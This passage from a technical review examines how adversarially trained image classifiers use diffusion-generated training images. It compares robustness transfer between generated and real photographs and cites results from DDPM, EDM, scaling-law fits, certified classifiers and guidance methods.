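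Robust accuracy falls further than clean accuracy in percentage points for CIFAR-10 and mild shifts, but not for every pair of real datasets. The difference mostly disappears in probits, except under some kinds of image damage.

### Real shifts beside generated ones

The DDPM-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had about 64% robust accuracy on generated images and 5.74 points less on CIFAR-10 photographs. By the line for CIFAR-10.1, a network with 64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 loses about 20 points on CIFAR-10.1, which contains new photographs from the same source. Robust accuracy therefore drops much less between good diffusion images and CIFAR-10 than between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

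This result is surprising but has plausible explanations. DDPM learned from the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so its images share their peculiarities, while CIFAR-10.1 is a fresh selection of photographs. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs may also be harder to classify. DDPM images may themselves be harder than CIFAR-10 photographs, which would hide part of the loss when the two are compared.

BigGAN's robust gap of 51.61 points, by contrast, is about as large as the 53-point fall from CIFAR-10 to artistic images in the table above. No set of ordinary photographs in the CIFAR-10 tests produces a gap nearly that large, which fits the earlier finding that the BigGAN test images were unusually easy.

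The robust loss exceeds the clean loss by about 7 points for the CIFAR-10 remakes, and the best guess for DDPM images was also about 7 points. This match is limited evidence, because the DDPM guess draws on two different networks. But it does mean that the DDPM figures don't require an explanation specific to generated images.

### Networks that trained on generated images

Robustness learned from generated images could still be more fragile, and so drop more when a network is tested on different photographs. The second and third rows of the table of networks provide a good test of this. Both are WRN-70-16 networks with almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but one was trained with extra photographs and the other with generated images. Robust accuracy fell by 23.45 points for the first and 23.48 for the second.

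The extra photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Li and colleagues also compared each network's result with the one the fitted line predicts from its robustness on CIFAR-10. The network trained with generated images did 0.74 points better than predicted, and the one trained with extra photographs did 0.71 points better. They conclude that extra real data has no clear advantage over generated data under these shifts. Real data did have an advantage when they changed the type of attack instead of the images.

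This evidence comes from one pair of networks, both of which also trained on the real CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained only on generated images could behave differently. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained without photographs would be the obvious one to test on CIFAR-10.1.

One WRN-28-10 in the benchmark lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, while its clean accuracy over all the shifts fell by an ordinary 18.7 points. It was trained with generated images by a method designed to reduce unnecessarily large margins. The generated images probably did not cause the drop, since a ResNet-18 trained by the same method, also with generated images, had no such problem. Some networks that used particular image-editing routines during training collapsed under noise in the same way. Li and colleagues could not identify the cause,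 but the case shows that robustness can fail severely under a shift without any sign of it in clean accuracy.

### Whether similar data keep more robustness

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several domains at once and tested them on a domain left out of training. A domain is a set of images with a common source or style. They measured both empirical robustness (resistance to actual attacks) and certified robustness (a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to some size can change the prediction).

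Both kinds carried over to the unseen domain. This sounds more hopeful than the results of Li and colleagues but is compatible with them, because a network whose robust accuracy falls from 66% to 43% still keeps about two-thirds of it. Training on several domains may also help, because the network has already had to handle differences between them. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on a single source, which is the usual practice.

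Alhamoud and colleagues measured visual similarity by the FID between the training domains and the unseen one, and found that it did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over. FID was also a poor guide to transfer from generators, since it ranked StyleGAN ahead of DDPM. Both results are reasons not to use FID to predict transfer, but they don't rule out a better distance measure. Nobody has computed ARC, the attacked-discriminator measure that ranked the generators well, for Alhamoud and colleagues' domains.

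Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a real medical application, where adding adversarially perturbed images to the training data made robustness transfer significantly better, with very little effect on clean accuracy.

### Whether robustness predicts clean accuracy after a shift

A network that resists attacks may also be more accurate on shifted images when nobody attacks it, but this is a separate question, because that higher accuracy wouldn't show how much robust accuracy the network keeps.

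The evidence is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to have higher clean accuracy on the shifted sets, though the more robust models were often more accurate to begin with. In Li and colleagues' much larger collection, robust accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in clean accuracy after the shifts for CIFAR-10, but 89% for ImageNet.

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether error under attack helps predict error on shifted data once ordinary error is known. They measured error under attack at two perturbation sizes, along with several other popular measures. Ordinary error on the original test data was the best single predictor of error on the shifted data, and after they adjusted for it, error under attack added little. In a statistical analysis of all the measures, error under attack varied together with ordinary error, while performance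 on shifted data had a separate component that error under attack barely captured.

The networks started from ordinary ImageNet training and had no adversarial training, so the result may not apply to robust classifiers. It still suggests that natural shifts and attacks are different kinds of change, and that robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

They also found that accuracy on artificially damaged images was a better guide for networks trained on artificial pictures, such as clip art and simulated scenes, and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real pictures and tested on artificial ones. The transfer gap is also from artificial to real images, whereas every shift in OODRobustBench starts from photographs.

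Li and colleagues note that research on adversarial attacks has mostly been separate from research on distribution shifts. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) still treats robustness to each as a separate property. It tests the first with PGD attacks and the second with familiar objects in a new setting or style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Both lines of work can easily miss robust accuracy on shifted photographs, because measuring it requires an attack and a shift together.

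### What this means for the four explanations

The comparison between real datasets favours the view that robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy to any shift. Networks trained only on photographs also lose more robust accuracy than clean accuracy on other photographs. This difference is clearest for mild shifts and shrinks or reverses for severe ones. The comparison supports almost as strongly the view that the gap comes from how accuracy is measured. Measured in probits, clean accuracy falls at least as much as robust accuracy on new photographs, so robustness doesn't seem especially hard to transfer.

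The view that generated images lie too far from real ones is a weaker explanation, at least for good diffusion images. Its theorem applies to any two distributions, so a loss of robustness between two sets of photographs doesn't contradict it. But if distance determines how much robustness transfers, CIFAR-10.1 should be further from CIFAR-10 than DDPM images are. Training the ARC discriminator to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-10.1 could test this, although 2,000 images may be too few to train it well.

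The remade test sets count against the near-training view but don't refute it. CIFAR-10.1 photographs come from the same source as the training set, so they should have nearly as many close neighbours in it as the original test photographs do, yet robust accuracy falls by about 20 points. Measuring the distances from both sets of test photographs to their nearest training images would show whether they do have similar numbers of close neighbours.

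None of these studies can distinguish a shifted test set from a harder one. That would require training a network on photographs like those in CIFAR-10.1 and testing it on both sets. The same control is missing for generated images. The results also do not explain why new photographs, or photographs in general, lie closer to the decision boundary than the images a network was trained on.

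## Whether better generators and more images close the gap

The two measured robust gaps, 5.74 points for DDPM and 51.61 points for BigGAN, date from 2021. Generators have improved a lot since then, and some classifiers now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. If flaws in the images cause the gap, better generators should have shrunk it. Nobody seems to have measured the gap again, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from comparing clean and robust accuracy on photographs across networks trained on generated images of varying quality and number.

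### From DDPM to EDM

Wang and colleagues kept the usual procedure almost unchanged but took their images from EDM, a 2022 diffusion model. People can't tell EDM's images from DDPM's by eye, but EDM has an FID of about 1.8, compared with 3.2 for DDPM. Each network below trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and a million generated images, with the same batch size, for 400 epochs (an epoch is 50,000 training images). The DDPM networks come from an earlier paper with its own training recipe.

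| Network | Generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 91.98% | 65.54% |

Clean accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller network and 3.4 for the larger, while robust accuracy rose by 1.8 for both. If the flaws in DDPM images mainly harmed robustness, robust accuracy should have risen more than clean accuracy.

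Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from how the images were labeled. EDM generated its images by class, while a classifier labeled the DDPM images. When Wang and colleagues generated EDM images without classes and labeled them with a classifier, the smaller network gained only 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy over DDPM, so clean accuracy still improved more.

A generator can also improve by learning from more photographs. For TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared an EDM trained on the dataset's own 100,000 images with one trained on all of ImageNet. With a million generated images from each, switching to the ImageNet EDM raised clean accuracy from 53.62% to 65.19% and robust accuracy from 23.40% to 31.30%, so clean accuracy again gained more points. Both gains are much larger than any on CIFAR-10, and they fit the argument from Schmidt and colleagues'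 toy problem that generated samples can't replace missing real ones.

### More images from the same generator

Adding more generated images mainly raises robust accuracy, while improving them raises clean accuracy too. Going from 1 million to 100 million DDPM images, along with longer training, raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy from 87.33% to 87.50% and its robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.38%. A million EDM images gave about the same robust accuracy as the 100 million DDPM images, and 3.6 points more clean accuracy.

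Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM images while holding the length of training fixed. The last column is the drop in robust accuracy from its best point to the end of training:

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Drop by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 9.1 points |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 5.4 |
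| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | none |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | none |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% | none |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 0.02 |

The first million generated images raised clean and robust accuracy a lot. The next 49 million added 0.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. These gains probably understate the value of the extra images, because each run drew only about 14 million generated images in total and couldn't have used most of the largest set. The million-image set also had an advantage because it was the only large set filtered for clear images.

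Longer training improves accuracy when the set of generated images is large. With 20 million images and a bigger batch size, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered both.

The gain also grows with the size of the attack. Huang and colleagues list accuracy for a WRN-28-10 trained briefly on a million EDM images and for one trained much longer on 20 million. The second network is 1.3 points more accurate on clean images, 1.8 points more accurate under attacks of size 2/255 and 4.0 points more accurate at 8/255.

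The sensitivity view predicts this if accuracy falls faster near the full perturbation budget than near zero. It didn't in the small CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested, but it does in the network trained on 20 million images. That network's accuracy falls by about 2 points for each 1/255 of perturbation up to 2/255, and by an average of 3.5 points for each 1/255 from there to 8/255. These figures are for photographs, but they suggest that current networks meet this condition.

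### The difference between training and test accuracy

Without generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test photographs. As Wang and colleagues added generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, until the gap stopped shrinking at around 500,000 images. They conclude that EDM produces some images that are hard to classify robustly. A simpler reason for the fall in training accuracy is that a network can't memorise millions of images as easily as 50,000.

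This difference includes memorisation, and three in ten of the training images were photographs, so it isn't the transfer gap. But the largest training sets almost remove the memorisation. A network that is trained on each generated image only once has not yet trained on the images in its next batch, so its accuracy on that batch is held-out accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks on generated images alone. Their training logs could therefore contain the robust accuracy on generated images that is missing from the transfer gap calculation. Using the logs would take almost no extra work, but the comparison would be valid only if the attacks on generated images and photographs were equally strong.

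### A formula for size, quantity and quality

Those networks came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. It tested 233 combinations of model and dataset, using eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights. Nearly every training set had between 5 million and 100 million images. The images had seven levels of quality, from an FID of 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). Five levels came from varying the number of sampling steps in EDM, since fewer steps give worse images. The other two came from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and from EDM with a second network guiding it towards realistic images.

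Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss on attacked test photographs with a sum of three terms. With their fitted values, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows. The second shrinks as the training set grows, but very slowly, since halving it takes about 20 times as many images. The third is a floor that no amount of scale can lower, and it rises as the images get worse.

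The formula describes loss, so a second fit converts it to robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For PFGM++ images, with an FID of 1.76, the floor is 0.48 × 2.76^0.16, or about 0.565. The line turns this into 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.565, or about 83%. That would be the limit for an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many such images. The same calculation gives:

| Images | FID | Loss floor | Limit on robust accuracy |
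|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 0.59 | 82% |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 0.56 | 83% |
| Hypothetical perfect images | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

At realistic sizes, perfect images would help less than the table suggests. For a network with 267 million weights and 100 million training images, the formula gives 71% robust accuracy at an FID of 1.76 and 74% at an FID of zero. Better images lower the minimum error, but they also increase the gain from additional images, so much of their benefit requires a larger training set. The researchers estimate that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance on attacked images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

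All these limits are fairly bold extrapolations. No network in the study came near 83%, and no generator has an FID of zero. The two exponents on FID come from three versions of EDM. The formula predicted the results for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which the researchers had left out of the fit, but it fits poorly when the data include the worst images, which have an FID of 35.54.

A more complicated formula covers all seven image qualities. Its rounded published values give limits of roughly 87% for perfect images and 79% for PFGM++. Both formulas imply that current images lower robust accuracy by several points, though they give different limits. An FID of zero also guarantees less than it appears to, because a generator could come close to it by copying its training photographs, and FID predicted robust accuracy less well than ARC did.

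The formula also can't show whether poor images harm robustness more than clean accuracy. It describes the TRADES loss, which is a term for unaltered images plus five times a term for how much the model's output changes under attack. Poor images could raise either term, and the study doesn't fit them separately.

### Whether poor images harm robustness more

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by training copies of a WRN-28-10 on photographs and a million generated images of varying quality, then reporting clean and robust accuracy for each. The older diffusion model in the last two rows dates from 2021.

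| Generated images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| EDM by class, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| EDM by class, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| EDM by class, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| EDM without classes, 5 steps | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| EDM without classes, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| Older model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
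| Older model, improved sampler | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |

Cutting EDM from 20 sampling steps to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 5.6 points. In probits, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.14, so the comparison again depends on the scale. The share of the benefit retained depends much less on the scale. Compared with using no generated images, the five-step images gave about two-thirds of the clean gain from the 20-step images, but less than two-fifths of the robust gain. This is probably the clearest sign that bad images harm robustness more than clean accuracy, and here both figures come from the same networks.

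The older diffusion model doesn't show the same pattern. Improving its sampler lowered the FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. These two gains are about equal, since clean accuracy varied by 0.15 points and robust accuracy by 0.12 when Wang and colleagues repeated one training run five times.

The two kinds of flawed image can rank in opposite orders on robust and clean accuracy. The older model's worst images gave 3.3 points more robust accuracy than five-step EDM images without classes, but 1.0 point less clean accuracy. A classifier labeled both sets, so the labels are unlikely to explain the difference. The type of flaw seems to matter as well as its severity, and a single score like FID can't capture both. Sehwag and colleagues compared seven generators with a wider range of faults, and across those generators robust accuracy varied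 about twice as much as clean accuracy.

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. They measured how many independent feature directions a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, and they think this may be because diffusion images are easier to classify than photographs. If so, a network could do very well on diffusion images and still have a transfer gap. But CIFAR-5m's diffusion images were harder to classify than photographs, so this may vary by generator.

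### Certified robustness

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so any gain could partly reflect attacks missing more of the adversarial examples that exist. Certified classifiers avoid this problem because their robustness is proven, usually using a limit on how quickly their output scores can change with the input.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added EDM images to the training of four such classifiers on CIFAR-10. For the first two, the budget is 8/255 per colour value. For the other two, it is 36/255 for the whole image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Each row shows the result for the longest training run and the best of three image counts.

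| Classifier | Clean accuracy, without → with | Certified accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet, no dropout | 54.81% → 54.75% | 36.50% → 41.78% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.19% → 62.02% | 34.00% → 37.53% |
| LOT, large | 76.62% → 81.42% | 64.39% → 69.05% |
| GloroNet, large | 79.33% → 80.28% | 65.21% → 68.12% |

Certified accuracy rose in all four, so generated images do improve robustness on photographs. Clean accuracy rose more than certified accuracy in two of the four and less in the other two. SortNet's certified accuracy rose because its margins grew, though it classified no more photographs correctly. LOT classified more photographs correctly with similar margins.

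Altstidl and colleagues added 1 million, 5 million or 10 million generated images to the training data, and each amount removed most of the difference between training and test accuracy. They measured this difference on unaltered images, so it doesn't measure how much robustness was lost in moving from generated images to photographs. The difference without generated images was still a good predictor of how much certified accuracy a classifier gained from them, with larger differences predicting larger gains.

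Dropout limits memorisation, and removing it from SortNet widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points. Without generated images, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, SortNet did slightly better without dropout, because memorisation was no longer a danger and dropout only hindered the classifier.

### The capacity of the classifier

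Larger networks benefit more from large sets of generated images. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from more than about 500,000 images in a WRN-28-10 and attributed this to its limited capacity. With a million images, a WRN-70-16 beat the WRN-28-10 by 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 points of robust accuracy. With 50 million images and longer training, it led by 1.0 and 3.5 points. In this second comparison, the lead in robust accuracy is also larger when measured in probits, at 0.10 against 0.07 for clean accuracy.

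A network can also be too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much compute as the previous record-holding network had required, but trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

The best balance between network size and number of images depends on image quality. With PFGM++ images, the ideal network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.56 and the ideal number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With the worst images, the powers were 0.73 and 0.27, so extra compute was better used on a larger network than on more images.

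The type of network also matters. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on the same 50 million EDM images that Wang's group had released. Their largest transformer reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for Wang's best network, but it trained for five times as many epochs. Because the images were the same, the extra 4.3 points of robust accuracy came entirely from the network and its training, so image quality was evidently not the only limit in 2023.

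Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of photographs and generated images. With generated images alone, it reached 94.41% clean accuracy and 73.56% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The best mixture, in which one image in ten was a photograph, gave 94.40% and 73.77%, so adding photographs did little to make up for whatever the EDM images lack.

### Current records and ImageNet

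The highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is now 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024, and found a WRN-94-16 in first place with 93.6% clean accuracy. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy is still about 25 points short of 100%, although some of that gap cannot be closed because some attacks change what a photograph shows.

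The last step to that record came from modifying a trained network, without new images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserted a filter before each activation function in the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Some of this gain may not be real, because the filter also blocks gradients near the average, which could weaken gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack only partly guards against this.

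Better generators have contributed less to recent progress than they did when EDM replaced DDPM. The best images available to Bartoldson and colleagues had an FID of 1.65, barely better than the 1.82 of the EDM images from a year earlier. Most of their 3-point improvement on the previous record probably came from a larger network and far more images.

On ImageNet, generated images have helped less than on CIFAR-10, though more than they used to. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points of robust accuracy from them. Huang and colleagues added 4 million images from a recent diffusion model to the adversarial training of two networks that had already learned general image features without labels. The budget was 4/255:

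| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.91% → 74.40% | 49.40% → 54.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.75% → 74.67% | 51.62% → 54.88% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.9 and 3.3 points for the two networks, compared with 9 points for a WRN-28-10 given a million images on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose less, by 2.5 and 0.9 points. Both networks are still well below the 62.12% robust accuracy that Amini and colleagues reached on ImageNet by adding their filter to the leading network of 2024.

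The number of images may partly explain the smaller gains. Four million generated images is only about three times the size of ImageNet's training set, while Bartoldson and colleagues generated 6,000 images for every photograph in CIFAR-10's. Nobody appears to have tried a similar ratio on ImageNet, where generating images and adversarial training both take far more compute.

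## Whether real images or different training methods close the gap

Besides improving the generator, researchers have mixed photographs back into the training set, selected or steered the generated images, changed what the network learns from each image, and used unlabeled real images. Most of these methods raise robust accuracy on photographs, but it is harder to tell whether they shrink the transfer gap, because the studies mostly report accuracy on real images alone. A method that adds three points on photographs may add as many on generated images, leaving the gap unchanged.

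### Mixing in photographs

Gowal and colleagues control the mixture with a number α, the share of photographs in each training batch. The network minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{photographs}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{generated}}$$

where both losses are measured on attacked images. At α = 1 the network trains on photographs alone, and at α = 0 on generated images alone. They trained a WRN-28-10 at a range of values for each generator.

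The best mixture of photographs and generated images gave 60.73% robust accuracy on photographs when the generated images came from DDPM and 55.99% when they came from BigGAN. Compared with training on generated images alone, adding photographs raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points with DDPM and 12.7 points with BigGAN.

If networks trained on a mix of real and generated images kept the same robust accuracy on generated images, the robust gap would shrink from 5.7 to 3.4 points for DDPM and from 51.6 to 39.0 for BigGAN. Nobody seems to have tested these networks on held-out generated images. They probably do slightly worse there because they trained on fewer generated images, and that would shrink the gap further. But a smaller gap wouldn't make BigGAN's images much more useful, since networks trained on the best mixture are only 1.6 points more robust than those trained on photographs alone.

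The best share of photographs depends on the generator, and was 80% for the blurry images from the Gaussian fit. Gowal and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Photographs have correct labels and come from the right distribution, but there are only 50,000 of them, and generated images add new examples. In their standard run, the network trains on about 20 million images, counting repeats. At 80% photographs, each photograph appears about 320 times, which makes robust overfitting more likely. At 30%, each photograph appears about 120 times, and each of a million generated images only 14 times.

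The best share of photographs in training seems to have fallen as generators improved. Sehwag and colleagues got their best results with DDPM images by giving photographs 40% of the weight in the loss. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on EDM images, and the best share was 10%. These experiments also used different networks and numbers of images, so the trend is only suggestive.

The number of real images should matter as well. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million, Gowal and colleagues kept the training mix at 80% real images and drew the rest from 5 million generated ones. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points for a ResNet-152 but only 0.2 for a ResNet-50.

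The best share of photographs lies between 0% and 100%, which fits Sehwag and colleagues' proposal that a network loses robustness both from the shift between generated and real images and from having too few training images. Photographs reduce the loss from the shift, while generated images reduce the loss from having too few images. If only distance from real images mattered, the best share would always be 100%. The same 40% weight also gave Sehwag and colleagues their highest clean accuracy, so photographs don't seem to fix a problem specific to robustness.

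### Choosing which generated images to use

Some generated images are more useful than others, and Sehwag and colleagues tried to identify them with a discriminator like the one behind ARC, trained under perturbations of up to 0.25/255. They scored each image by the discriminator's confidence that the image was generated, after an attacker had lowered that confidence as far as the perturbation budget allowed. An image with a low score is hard to tell from a photograph.

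Researchers sorted 6 million DDPM images by score into ten equal groups, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training on lower-scoring groups gave higher robust accuracy on test photographs, with the lowest-scoring group beating the highest by up to 4 points.

This is some of the cleaner evidence for the view that distance matters, because the generator, the labelling classifier and the number of images are the same for every group. The comparison of seven generators varied many things at once. High-scoring images may still have other faults, such as wrong labels, and Sehwag and colleagues don't report clean accuracy by group. If clean accuracy also varied by 4 points, the result wouldn't help explain why robustness transfers less readily.

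In practice, selection helped much less. They generated 15 million images and kept the 10 million with the lowest scores:

| Network | Attack limit | Clean accuracy, random → selected | Robust accuracy, random → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Largest single change | 84.4% → 84.6% | 55.6% → 55.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | Largest single change | 86.7% → 87.0% | 60.3% → 60.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Overall size | 89.9% → 89.8% | 74.0% → 74.4% |
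| WRN-34-10 | Overall size | 90.8% → 90.8% | 77.1% → 77.8% |

Robust accuracy rises by an average of 0.2 points under attacks that cap the largest change to any one pixel (the usual test), and by about 0.5 under attacks that cap the overall size of the change. The paper's summary attributes both averages to the usual test, but its detailed results don't support that. Discarding a third of the images can't help much if most of the remaining ones were already fine. A separate filter added another 0.1 points by removing images that two labelling classifiers disagreed about and neither labelled confidently.

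### When a different distribution trains a better classifier

Selection assumes that the most realistic images are the best ones to train on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail in Schmidt and colleagues' toy problem, where the real examples form two clouds centred at μ and −μ. The generated examples come from equally wide clouds centred at μ̃ and −μ̃. A rough classifier, trained on a few real examples, labels the generated ones. The final classifier's weights are the average of all the examples, after flipping the sign of those in the negative class.

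With enough generated examples, the best centres for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy are different:

$$\tilde\mu_{\text{clean}}=c\,\mu \qquad\qquad \tilde\mu_{\text{robust}}=c\,(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)$$

Here c is any positive number and **1** is a list of ones, so the robustness formula subtracts the attack budget ε from every coordinate.

For example, suppose the data has two coordinates, μ is (1, 0.5), the noise has standard deviation 1 and ε is 0.5. The attacker can erase the signal in the second coordinate and halve it in the first. A classifier trained on generated examples that match the real distribution learns to use both coordinates, and reaches 86.8% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy on real examples. If the generated examples are centred at (0.5, 0) instead, the classifier learns to ignore the second coordinate. Clean accuracy drops to 84.1%, but robust accuracy rises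 to 69.1%. A perfect copy of the real distribution is therefore not the best training set for robustness, even with unlimited examples.

Moving the generated classes further apart also helps when examples are scarce. With centres at cμ and −cμ, and under some conditions on the noise and budget, Ouyang and colleagues prove that average robust accuracy reaches 99.9% if the number of generated examples ñ satisfies

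$$\tilde n\ \ge\ \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of real examples and d the number of dimensions. Doubling c halves the requirement. They checked the effect of c in simulations with a smaller and a larger training set, which for real examples meant 10 and 100. All the accuracies are on real examples:

| Training examples | Clean, smaller set | Robust, smaller set | Clean, larger set | Robust, larger set |
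|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90.2% | 68.4% | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| Generated, c = 0.5 | 75.6% | 46.1% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Generated, c = 1 | 88.7% | 65.6% | 97.0% | 82.4% |
| Generated, c = 1.5 | 94.0% | 76.0% | 97.4% | 83.4% |

Training on generated examples with c = 1.5 gives better results than training on real ones in every column, but it also creates a transfer gap. At c = 1 the two distributions are identical, so the gap is zero. At c = 1.5 the generated classes are further apart than the real ones, so the classifier does better on generated examples than on real ones. In this model, a remedy raises robustness on real data while widening the gap. For anyone concerned about attacks on photographs, that is preferable to a small gap and a weaker classifier.

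Ouyang and colleagues tried to get the same effect from a diffusion model by pushing images apart as it generates them. At each denoising step, they compute a contrastive loss from the features of all the images in the batch. The loss is high when an image lies close to images other than its chosen partner. They add the gradient of this loss to the model's predicted noise and continue denoising, so the diffusion model needs no retraining.

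Guidance produced small gains on images. Across two samplers and three set sizes on CIFAR-10, guided images changed robust accuracy relative to unguided ones by −0.1 to +0.7 points, with an average of +0.3, and raised clean accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. Repeated runs varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so several of these differences could be chance. On a traffic-sign dataset, unguided images raised robust accuracy from 46.0% to 56.0%, and guidance added 0.3 points.

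Real images may be too different from the model's round clouds. In the model, c moves the classes apart without changing the variety within each class. A diffusion model may not be able to separate the classes without also changing that variety, and BigGAN's filtered images show that clear classes are of little use without variety.

### Learning from the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model has to recognise a good deal about an image to remove noise from it, and the usual procedure throws this knowledge away once the images exist. Huang and colleagues use it as an extra training signal, which they call diffusion representation alignment:

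1. Take a training image, add a little noise, and pass it through a frozen diffusion model. Record the activations partway through the model as a list of numbers, h.
2. Attack the same training image with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training, and record the classifier's features for the attacked version.
3. Pass those features through a small three-layer network, which translates them into the diffusion model's format. Call the result z.
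4. Update the classifier and the small network together to minimise

$$L_{\text{adversarial training}}-\lambda\cos(z,h)$$

The cosine is 1 when z and h point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2 in the experiments. Since h comes from the unattacked image, the classifier learns to extract the same content whether or not the image has been attacked. Only the classifier remains after training, so it runs as fast as before. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

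The budget below is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
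| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53% → 69.95% | 36.52% → 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75% → 76.23% | 51.62% → 52.95% |
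| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

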